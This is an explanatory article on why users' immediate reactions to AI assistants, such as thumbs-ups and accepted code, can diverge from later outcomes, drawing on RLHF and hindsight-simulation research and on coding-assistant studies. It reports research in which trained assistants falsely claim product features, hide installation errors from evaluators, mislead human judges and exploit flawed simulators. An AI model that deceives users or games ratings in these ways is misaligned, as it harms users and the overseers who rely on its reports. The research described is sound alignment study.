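# Immediate user reactions and later outcomes as evidence of what serves the user

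## What counts as an immediate reaction, a later outcome and an informed interest

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write code, draft letters, explain homework and give advice. The companies that build them need to know which replies help people, both to compare versions and to train the models. The easiest evidence to collect is the user's immediate reaction. People say thank you, copy the text, accept the code or press a thumbs-up button, usually within seconds or minutes. Other evidence appears much later, when the program crashes, the exam is over or the advice has cost money. By then it is often hard to tell how much the reply contributed to the outcome.

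A user's immediate reaction to a reply and its later outcome can give conflicting evidence about whether the reply served the user. This matters most in training, where developers use evidence about past replies to shape future ones.

### How a judgement becomes a reward

To train an assistant, developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt and a scoring system gives each reply a score, called the reward. The training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It uses only this score, so it reinforces whatever raises the score.

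People can't score every reply a model writes during training. A common approach, outlined in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is to collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict them. Its predictions supply the reward. Often, each judgement is a person's choice between two replies. The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn these choices into scores. It sets the probability that reply A beats reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. A new reply is then rewarded for resembling replies that people picked, whether or not anyone found out how those replies worked in practice.

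Developers can also take judgements from a product's own logs. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model at Meta to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They used a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the reply, and whether it got a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so they raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. They then used the predicted chance of a heart as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its coding model from live use. In a cycle of about five hours, the company releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model,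 tests it and releases the next version.

Developers train models on more than human reactions. OpenAI also rewards correctness and safety, and Sharma and colleagues note that developers now generate much training data from written specifications of how a model should behave. But Sharma and colleagues add that human feedback still has a central role and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Cost is a large part of the reason. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for well-being, points out that labels from a single session are cheap, while developers rarely measure longer-run outcomes and find them hard to turn into a training signal.

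### Reactions, outcomes and hindsight ratings

An immediate reaction is what a user does or says during or just after a reply. Some reactions are deliberate judgments, such as a thumbs-up. Others are by-products of the user's work, such as copying a paragraph, and these are plentiful but ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this ambiguity as Y = Y* × T. Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that liking, and Y, the copy recorded in the log, is 1 only if both are. A missing copy may therefore mean that the user didn't like the reply or that they weren't disposed to copy it. Suppose users like 80% of both factual and chatty answers, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 2% of the chatty ones they like. The log will show copy rates of 40% and 1.6%, even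 though users liked both kinds equally often.

The equation also wrongly assumes that nobody copies a reply they do not like. A programmer may well copy doubtful code to test it. Even a perfect estimate of Y* would measure only whether users liked a reply, and users also copy wrong answers that look right.

A later outcome is an event in the world after someone has used the reply, such as a crash, a failed exam or a returned purchase. It happens whether or not anyone notices. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) documents an example from a project to translate a proof in quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. On 27 March 2026, a definition added to the project made one statement trivially true, because the statement's two sides were now the same thing under different names. Lean accepted it, as it should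 accept any tautology. Automated reviewers flagged the problem 29 days later. Until then, the defect was present but no record of anyone's opinion would have shown it.

A hindsight rating is the user's own judgement of a reply, given once the later outcome is known. It differs from the outcome itself, though people easily confuse the two because both come late and seem more trustworthy than a quick thumbs-up. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured them separately in an experiment with 200 online participants. Each participant had a shopping requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to learn about the available products from a chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The experimenters separately calculated a "true utility": 0 for buying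 nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

For a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating averaged 3.74 and the hindsight rating 2.65. True utility averaged −0.16, which is worse than if every participant had bought nothing, so hindsight moved the ratings in the right direction. But hindsight could not correct every rating. Participants who bought nothing received no new information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable product could not find out and had no reason to lower their rating.

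Users can also have regrets when nothing went wrong in the ordinary sense. In conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Sharma and colleagues found users who sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They objected that the words were not their own, and a user could object to this even if the message achieved its purpose. A user's contentment or regret therefore doesn't reliably show whether a program or message worked. For studies of long-term chatbot use, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar distinction between repeated endorsement, which is a behavioural signal, and lower satisfaction with one's human relationships, which is a reported outcome. Neither can substitute for the other.

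### From seconds to months

A programmer accepts or ignores a code suggestion within seconds. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) defined the acceptance rate of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, as the fraction of displayed suggestions that the developer accepts into the file. The rate was 27%.

Retention measures whether accepted text is still there minutes later. Ziegler and colleagues checked after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes, and counted untouched suggestions separately from lightly edited ones. They reasoned that a suggestion that proves wrong after acceptance wastes the time spent both reading and deleting it. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, tuning for acceptance alone risked favouring many short, simple suggestions, and the company now also tracks how many accepted characters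 stay in the code.

The user may write again in the hours after a reply. Jackson and colleagues report that at Cursor, feedback on a suggested edit comes within an hour, though they expect longer gaps as the model takes on longer tasks. Whether a follow-up message is evidence of a reaction or an outcome depends on its content. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint is a reaction to the reply itself. A message reporting an error from a program the user has just run is evidence of an outcome, even if it arrives sooner.

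Merging a proposed change (a pull request) into a project's main code has traditionally taken days, but changes written by AI agents are often merged faster. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests on public GitHub projects were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that among agents' attempts to fix performance problems, the median was 1.2 hours for merged changes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones. Some of the rejections involved no decision, because the agent Devin closed its own pull requests after a week without activity. However long it takes, a merge is an acceptance, sometimes by a second person who has read the code carefully. When it comes within six minutes and without comment, it probably adds little evidence beyond the first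 click.

Bug reports tend to take weeks, because most faults appear only when the software is used. In *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reporting, 70.1% of the reports that people wrote with AI help came from running the software, as did 65.7% of those with no recorded AI role. Reports of bugs discovered by an AI came mostly from reading source code, which may eventually shorten the wait. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 agent pull requests for 30 days after the merge. In that time, 22.9% had a later fix that touched the same files, but inspection showed that only 4.5% had one that repaired the change itself. About half of the first fixes came in the first week.

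The gap between 22.9% and 4.5% is a reason not to count every later edit as a failure. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) makes the same point about individual lines of code. Among lines that were later changed, whether they came from an agent's pull request or a human's, the median time to the change was about 40 days. Only around a third of the changes to agents' code were bug fixes, and much of the rest added features or adapted the code to new surroundings.

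Outcomes in health, money and education can take months to appear. A student who relies on an assistant all term gets a grade at the end, a borrower learns after a year of payments what a refinanced loan has cost, and a change of diet may not show in a blood test until the next check-up. By then the person has usually consulted other people, changed plans and asked the assistant many more questions.

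### Informed interest

The working standard is that an assistant should serve the user's informed interest, rather than any of these events in itself. A user's informed interest is what they would want from a reply if they knew the relevant facts, including the reply's likely consequences. The shopper in the experiment liked being told that the television had 8K resolution, but if they had known that it did not, they would have wanted to be told the truth.

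The standard of informed interest assumes that the user knows more but has the same aims. Someone who wants a quick, ugly script for a single afternoon has no informed interest in a well-documented one, even if a professional would prefer it. Sharma and colleagues insist on keeping the user's aims fixed in personal matters, where an assistant with good intentions can do harm by substituting its own values for the user's. The standard also means that nobody can determine informed interest directly from a log. The "true utility" measure used by Liang and colleagues comes close to measuring it directly, but only because the experimenters had fixed in advance what each participant wanted.

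The word "likely" matters in the definition because good advice can turn out badly. Suppose a user must choose between two suppliers that charge the same price, and one delivers late 5% of the time and the other 25%. The assistant recommends the more punctual one, which then delivers late when the other would have been on time. The recommendation was still the best one given the facts available, and a user who understood the odds would want the same advice next time. As the term is used from here on, a user's informed interest depends on the facts available when the assistant replied, including those it could have learned by asking. Philosophers have proposed more demanding versions of the idea.

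### The invoice

The owner of a small wholesale business asks an assistant for a function that totals an invoice with tax. The function calculates the tax on each line, rounds it to the nearest cent and adds up the results. The owner tries it on a three-line invoice, sees a plausible figure, accepts the code and thanks the assistant. Ten minutes later the code is still in place, and the owner doesn't complain afterward. When the owner closes the month's books three weeks later, the tax total is wrong.

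The delay occurs because the error on each item is too small to notice. A 10% tax on a €1.16 item is 11.6 cents, which the function rounds up to 12. If the business sells 5,000 of these items in a month, each on a separate line, the function calculates €600 in tax, while 10% of the month's €5,800 in sales is €580. With mixed prices the errors partly cancel, so the discrepancy would be smaller and would vary from month to month.

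The error may have come from the reply, the request or a later change. If the owner had said that tax is due on the total, rounding each line was a mistake from the start. If the request didn't mention rounding, the assistant picked one of two common conventions when it could have asked. The owner may also have edited the function in the second week, say to add a discount, and subtracted it at the wrong point. Or the tax authority may have required rounding by line when the assistant wrote the function and switched to rounding the total before the month was out, so that unchanged code became incorrect. More than one of these can be true at once, and telling them apart takes the code's history and some tests, because the thanks in the log would be the same in every case.

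## Why a satisfied user can still end up worse off

When the wholesaler thanked the assistant for the invoice function, the books were still in order. The owner had seen one plausible total and expected later ones to be right too. If a reply's value depends on what happens after the user acts on it, any immediate rating includes a forecast like this. The user has to guess whether the code will keep working or the product will suit them, and they base much of that guess on the reply they are rating. So a reply can earn a higher rating by making the user expect better results, even if it doesn't lead to them.

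*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people answering questions with and without access to incorrect AI advice. Access lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points but raised people's confidence by about 46 points on the study's scale. When participants were rewarded for accuracy, confidence still rose by about 36 points and accuracy fell by about as much as before. Participants did not rate the assistant, but someone who feels sure of a wrong answer will probably think well of its source.

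Random errors in users' forecasts tend to cancel out over many ratings. Training on the ratings biases the forecasts upward, because it reinforces whatever raises them, and exaggeration may be easier to learn than better advice. Liang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it becomes a target.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

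Liang and colleagues put the difference between expected and actual results into symbols. Suppose a conversation ends at time k and the user then acts for N further steps. The user's utility over that period is

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what the user does, and θ stands for the user's preferences. The function r gives the gain or loss at that step for someone with those preferences, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

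Events can go many ways, so the next quantity is an average. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility to expect if the world is in state s when the conversation ends and the user leaves it in state of mind z. The state s includes facts that the user may not know, such as a television's resolution. The state of mind z includes whatever the assistant has led the user to believe. Two different values follow, depending on where s comes from:

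- The foresight value is the average of EU(s, z; θ) when s follows the user's own beliefs, b(s | z).
- The hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z; θ) when s follows the beliefs of a world model, P(s | w). A world model is a system that predicts what happens in the world, and w is the information it has.

In both values, z affects what the user does next, as it should, since people act on what they believe. In the foresight value, z also affects the outcome the user expects, so an assistant can raise that value by changing z without changing anything else in the world. It can't raise the hindsight value this way as long as w contains nothing the assistant has told the user. Both values use the same preferences θ, so the hindsight value comes close to measuring the user's informed interest, to a degree that depends on the quality of the world model.

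### Two replies about a television

In one of the study's examples, a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the three on offer has that resolution. The scoring is the same as in the experiment with 200 people. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable product scores −1, and buying a suitable one scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

If an honest assistant tells the customer that no television meets their requirements, the customer leaves and scores 0. If a dishonest assistant promises that two of the sets are 8K, the customer buys the cheaper one and scores −1, but doesn't know this when rating the assistant. A customer who believes the promise with probability p, and thinks they have found the cheapest suitable set, expects a score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1. At p = 0.9 that is 0.8, so the false reply looks better than the honest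 one by 0.8 when it is actually worse by 1. The purchase seems worthwhile whenever p is above one half, and a more convincing promise raises the expected score without changing the actual one.

In a second example, sets A and C both have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while B costs $1,010 and has no resolution listed. A model that Liang and colleagues had trained on immediate feedback told the simulated customer that B was 8K, and the customer bought it. A model trained with hindsight recommended C. If B is unsuitable, buying C scores 1,438/1,438 = 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860 ≈ 0.77, and buying B scores −1.

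But B's resolution was unknown and could have been 8K, in which case B would score 1 and C only 1,010/1,438, about 0.70. If q is the chance that B is 8K, B has the higher expected score only when 2q − 1 exceeds 1 − 0.30q, meaning q is above roughly 87%. An assistant with no information about the resolution had no grounds for betting that B was 8K, and even less for presenting that as a fact.

### What a rater cannot see or check

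Two papers from 2024 had already looked at raters who lacked the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what an assistant has done. In its main example, the assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can hide failures by adding a command that discards error messages. A failed installation loses 5 points, and one that the assistant hides loses 5 + r, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

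If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator suspects with probability p that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried, which carries no penalty. The evaluator therefore expects a loss of p(5 + r) from a silent log, compared with 5 from a visible failure, so hiding is rewarded whenever p < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so even an evaluator who is 80% sure of a cover-up rewards it, since 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 is less than 5. Hiding errors carries no penalty when installation succeeds, because the log looks the same with or without the command that hides them. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in this small environment, the agents switched from hiding to honest logging at the predicted threshold.

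Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. Compared with the best available behaviour, the assistant looks better to the evaluator and makes the evaluator overestimate its results more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the assistant makes the evaluator underestimate its results less, but leaves the evaluator worse off. For example, an evaluator who doubts that a silent installation succeeded can push the assistant to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that optimising appearances can go wrong only in these two ways when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Under that condition, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any policy that is best but doesn't look it.

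The proof assumes unlimited feedback and evaluators who choose according to a simple formula. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then asked real people to judge the results. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training procedure that uses a preference model.) Evaluators had three minutes per story question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

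Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely changed correctness. On the story questions, when the reward came from a preference model built for the task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before. They accepted 47.9% of incorrect programs, up from 29.6%, although they spent slightly longer checking the trained model's code.

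In the programming experiment, the reward was 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, some incorrect programs passed all of the evaluators' own tests. On one problem, the trained model's program did so while passing only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find. The wholesaler's three-line invoice was the same kind of test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's errors misled people far less often.

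The story results are weaker than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found in the code that the training program cut each story to 482 tokens (the word fragments that models process), although the stories average about 5,000. The remaining text did not contain the answer in about 86–88% of cases, and the preference models were given none of the story. A model trained without the text it needs can't learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound convincing.

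Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups, and also switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and scores no longer rose without a rise in accuracy. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the score no longer rose as accuracy fell. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where length limits had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

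Wen and colleagues' human data still show that people can get worse at catching a model's errors. The data are much weaker evidence of how often this happens under competent training, because a large part of the effect came from a set-up in which neither the model nor its scorer could see the facts. However, ordinary users often judge advice without the facts, and the assistant in the shopping study had everything it needed to be honest.

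### Training on satisfaction

Liang and colleagues trained assistants for three kinds of advice: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each scenario had three options with a price and eight features, and a listing could mark a feature as present, mark it as absent or leave it out. Only the assistant could read the listings. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the judge. As the judge, it read conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the one whose service it rated more satisfactory. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice to use in training.

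In all three settings, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility. The largest reported gap was in shopping, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, in which the model keeps writing new replies and a preference model scores them. Satisfaction reached the equivalent of 4.94 out of 5, while average utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, and none scores below −1, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement. With DPO, which adjusts the model directly to a fixed set of comparisons, utility fell less, to −0.51. This fits the idea that optimising a flawed measure harder does more damage, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

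*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same shopping data, varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. When the listing didn't mention the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed it was there 20.9% of the time before training on satisfaction and 84.5% after. When the listing stated that the feature was absent, false claims that it was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question. They concluded that training had left these beliefs mostly intact but had weakened the link between them and what the model told customers.

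Some of the harm came from statements that were literally true. An assistant might praise a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. Before training, a misleading but true statement was associated with a 0.49 drop in the customer's utility, holding other kinds of misleading language constant. After training, the drop was 0.89, larger than for unsupported claims. Checking only for false statements would miss these replies.

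Liang and colleagues used a language model to stand in for customers, and checked it by giving ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and people's purchases matched the model's 95% of the time. This is reassuring, but ten scenarios is a small sample. If the majority agreed with the model in only 75% of scenarios overall, ten matches in a row would still occur about 6% of the time. The majority preference also doesn't show how many customers would have disagreed. The study appeared in the proceedings of a July 2026 conference, but the assistants it trained were models from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model might mislead users more skilfully or find honest ways to please them.

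### Letting the rater see the result

The obvious remedy is to ask for the rating later. In practice that means waiting for real outcomes, which is slow, and letting people come to real harm in order to learn from it. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. The assistant talks with a customer, real or simulated, who has a requirement and can't see the listings.
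2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A world model produces the result. It might report that the television has 4K resolution when the customer needed 8K.
4. The evaluator sees the conversation together with the result, and only then gives a rating or chooses between two conversations.
5. Training uses these judgements exactly as it would use immediate ones.

Llama-3.1-70B also served as the world model in the experiments. Under "partial hindsight" the customer learned only about the product they had bought, as a real buyer would, while under "oracle hindsight" they learned everything about all three products.

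A theorem in the study supports looking further ahead. If rewards at each step lie between r_min and r_max, an evaluator who sees N steps past the conversation misjudges the difference between two courses of events by at most γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the maximum error is 18 for N = 0, about 2.2 for N = 20 and about 0.09 for N = 50. It shrinks because discounting gives less weight to later steps, which are the ones the evaluator has not seen. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees the earlier steps accurately.

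With partial hindsight, average utility in the shopping task was 0.18 under both PPO and DPO, up from −0.71 and −0.51 with immediate feedback. It was still well short of the 1 that a customer scores by buying the cheapest suitable product. Satisfaction was lower than with immediate feedback, at about 3.8 out of 5 under PPO, so a developer who compared the two PPO models on satisfaction alone would have picked the one that left customers worse off. The type of feedback also affected results on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on question-answering items fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after hindsight training.

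The experiment with 200 people compared two such models, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. About 100 participants used each model.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

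The regret rate is based on whether buyers kept or returned what they had bought. The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, which is well within the noise for groups of this size, so no one could have used them to tell which assistant was better. The hindsight model did much better on the other three measures.

Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the model trained with hindsight, where participants who had done well tended to be more pleased, but found no significant correlation for the model trained on immediate feedback. A user's reaction may therefore be fair evidence about an assistant until the assistant is trained to provoke that reaction.

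The experiment was simpler than ordinary advice-seeking. Participants chose among three actions, such as asking about the feature or the price, and got pre-generated replies, so a suspicious participant could not challenge the assistant. The task took about five minutes, and participants spent none of their own money. The researchers assigned each participant one absolute requirement, which a product either met or did not. People who seek advice about their own lives, as participants in some other studies have done, seldom have aims that simple.

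A television's resolution is fixed before the conversation starts, so hindsight in this experiment revealed a fact that already existed. That makes the case closer to Lang and colleagues' hidden error message than to a real forecast. When the result depends on chance or on other people, showing an evaluator one simulated future could also mislead them, because sound advice can turn out badly through bad luck.

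### When the simulation is wrong

Simulated outcomes can be false, but Liang and colleagues argue that an assistant won't learn to take advantage of this. They write that errors in the world model are independent of what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has "no incentive to distort them".

If the world model works only from the listing, nothing the assistant says can make it report 8K for a 4K television. But the assistant still influences which television the customer buys, and a faulty world model scores some purchases too highly. If it wrongly treats set B as 8K, a customer who buys B scores 1 in the simulation but −1 in reality. Training will then favour whatever persuades customers to buy B, including false promises, which are effective at this.

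If the world model gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, a purchase worth 1 would earn a reward of 0.8 on average, and one worth −1 would earn −0.8. The better purchase would still earn more, so training would only be slower. But if the world model repeatedly misjudges the same kind of product, the worse purchase can earn more, and the model being trained can learn which products are misjudged.

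*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it produces such a reversal, with one policy ranked strictly above another in the model but below it in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, as it is for anything that can write free text. The result does not establish that training will find the reversed pair, or that the user would lose much if it did. For a looser definition of exploitation, the paper derives a limit on how far ahead one can safely simulate. This limit is in tension with Liang and colleagues' theorem, in which looking further ahead always brings the evaluator closer to the truth. With an imperfect simulator, looking further ahead captures more of the future but also gives errors more time to accumulate.

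In the shop, a worse simulator did little harm. Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. Under PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 and the satisfaction score rose slightly. Exploiting the simulator would lower utility and raise satisfaction, and both changes are larger than the reported uncertainties, so the assistant may have exploited the weaker simulator a little. Even so, 0.12 is far above −0.71. But a world model in this task mostly has to check a listing against a requirement, and simulating a diet or a lawsuit would leave much more room for consistent mistakes.

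Even if the simulator makes no mistakes, an incentive to mislead can survive because partial hindsight omits the options the user passed over. In one failure Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them at $950 and B had them at $770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A qualified. The customer bought A and overpaid by $180, for a utility of 0.81 (770/950). The simulated result would have confirmed that A's racks were adjustable, but it couldn't reveal the overpayment because it covered only A. Training had removed the kind of lie that partial hindsight would expose, but not this one. Oracle hindsight would expose it, but real customers rarely learn about the products they passed over.

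Keeping the conversation out of the world model's input is also easier for shopping than for other tasks. A television has the same resolution however the assistant describes it, but an employer's response to a cover letter depends on what the assistant wrote, so a simulator needs the letter as input to predict that response. *CollabLLM* (2025) uses a related method that has the same problem. It scores a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation from that reply, so training can reward a clarifying question that only helps three turns later. But the reply can also influence the simulated user, and if that user is more trusting than real people are, a persuasive but wrong reply can still earn a high score.

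## Accepted code and what later turns out to be wrong with it

In the shopping experiments, the researchers had to simulate what happened after a purchase, but software development leaves real records. The editor logs which suggestions it displayed and which ones the programmer accepted, and a version-control system such as Git keeps every saved change, called a commit. Later, tests, users or maintainers may expose a fault. Researchers can use these records to compare what programmers thought of a suggestion with how the code turned out.

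### Shown and accepted

The programmer may not have read a suggestion that the editor displayed. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a suggestion appeared whenever the programmer stopped typing for more than two seconds. People were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept suggestions they had asked for, so the acceptance rate depends partly on how often the editor shows suggestions unasked.

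Suppose a programmer accepts 30 out of 100 suggestions, and a filter then hides 50 that they would have rejected. The acceptance rate doubles to 60%, but the programmer ends up with the same code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, built such a filter from 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Before a suggestion appeared, the filter predicted whether the programmer would accept it, and it was right 92% of the time on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions. Its most useful inputs included the editor version and the share of past suggestions the programmer had accepted, neither of which describes the suggested code.

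Accepted suggestions also tended to come from older versions of the editor, which the company said were usually paired with older models. This weakens the case for using acceptance as a measure of quality, although programmers who update early may be harder to please.

Accepting a suggestion shows that the programmer wanted the text in the file at that moment. But Mozannar and colleagues point out that programmers often accept one just to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it or put off checking it.

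Their experiment tested whether people's reactions to a model matched their performance with it. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve a series of short coding tasks. Some worked alone, and others had a model that either completed their code or answered questions in a chat window. Hidden tests decided whether each solution was correct. Three of the models came in both forms:

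| Model | Code suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating (1–10) | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 4.19 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.09 | 78 seconds shorter |

People finished tasks faster with the larger CodeLlama model than with the smaller one, yet they accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and rated it less helpful. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Its chat replies also took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other models'.

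The reversal is suggestive, but the gap between 5% and 9% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The speed difference is better supported, with people using the larger model in the chat version working 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, and all three are now old.

Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, word for word, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model stayed more often than those from the smaller one, which fits the speed results better than acceptance rates do. However, this check covers only accepted suggestions. People accepted the smaller model's suggestions 1.8 times as often, so a larger share of all its suggestions may still have stayed in the code.

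### Why GitHub changed its measure

GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot's suggestions. This target favors short, simple suggestions because they are quick to check and seldom wrong. Suppose one version of a model mostly completes variable names and closing brackets, averaging 10 characters, and programmers accept 50 out of every 100 suggestions. Another version suggests whole statements of 80 characters, and programmers accept 30 out of every 100 but soon delete half of those. The first version has the higher acceptance rate, but the second leaves more code in the file, 1,200 characters compared with 500.

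GitHub has since added a measure, "accepted and retained characters", which would favour the second version because it gives longer suggestions more weight. GitHub reports that a newer model raised this count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Since both improved, the result can't show which measure to rely on when they conflict.

Counting characters introduces a different bias, because longer code isn't necessarily better. During reinforcement learning, an early version of GitHub's model produced overlong completions padded with comments, and the company had to penalise this padding. GitHub doesn't say that it was rewarding the model for retained characters, but padding would raise that count if programmers left the comments in place.

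GitHub separately tests whether suggestions work by automatically inserting them into projects with good test coverage, building the program and running the tests. Yet in its guide for administrators, GitHub tells them that a rising acceptance rate "suggests increasing trust and usefulness". Trust can grow without the suggestions becoming more useful, particularly when programmers can't see what is wrong with the code.

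### Retained, and still wrong

Retention means that nobody has removed the code yet, which is stronger evidence of correctness when faults are easy to spot. Suppose 20 out of 100 accepted pieces of code are faulty, and programmers delete 10% of the sound ones within ten minutes because they change their plans. If they also delete half of the faulty ones, 72 sound and 10 faulty pieces remain, and the faulty share drops from 20% to about 12%. If the faults are invisible at first, programmers delete only 10% of the faulty pieces too, so 18 remain and the faulty share is still 20%. The wholesaler's rounding error was invisible at first, so the function's survival after ten minutes was no evidence that the tax would be right.

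Security flaws are often invisible too, since insecure code can do everything its author intended. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked 47 people to complete five security-related programming tasks. All of them could search the web, and 33 also had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. People with the assistant gave fewer secure answers on four of the tasks:

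| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in the language C, gave mixed results. On every task, the people with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure. Among them, those who gave insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who gave secure ones, with average trust ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 respectively on the file task.

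One participant received working code for signing a message, added a missing import, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed. The tests were a sensible way to check that the code worked, but they didn't check whether it was secure, and it wasn't.

Perry and colleagues treated copying as acceptance. Participants copied the assistant's output most often on the database task, where people without security experience copied 25.3% of outputs and people with it copied 6.7%. On that task, at least, the people least able to judge the code accepted it most often. Of the secure answers, 87% needed substantial edits to the assistant's output. Many of them would therefore have scored poorly on a retention measure based on unchanged text.

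The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person changes its percentages by about 7 points. When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Other results from the period were milder. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), which reviews this research, describes an experiment in C in which an assistant led to 10% more security bugs.

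### Code that reaches a commit
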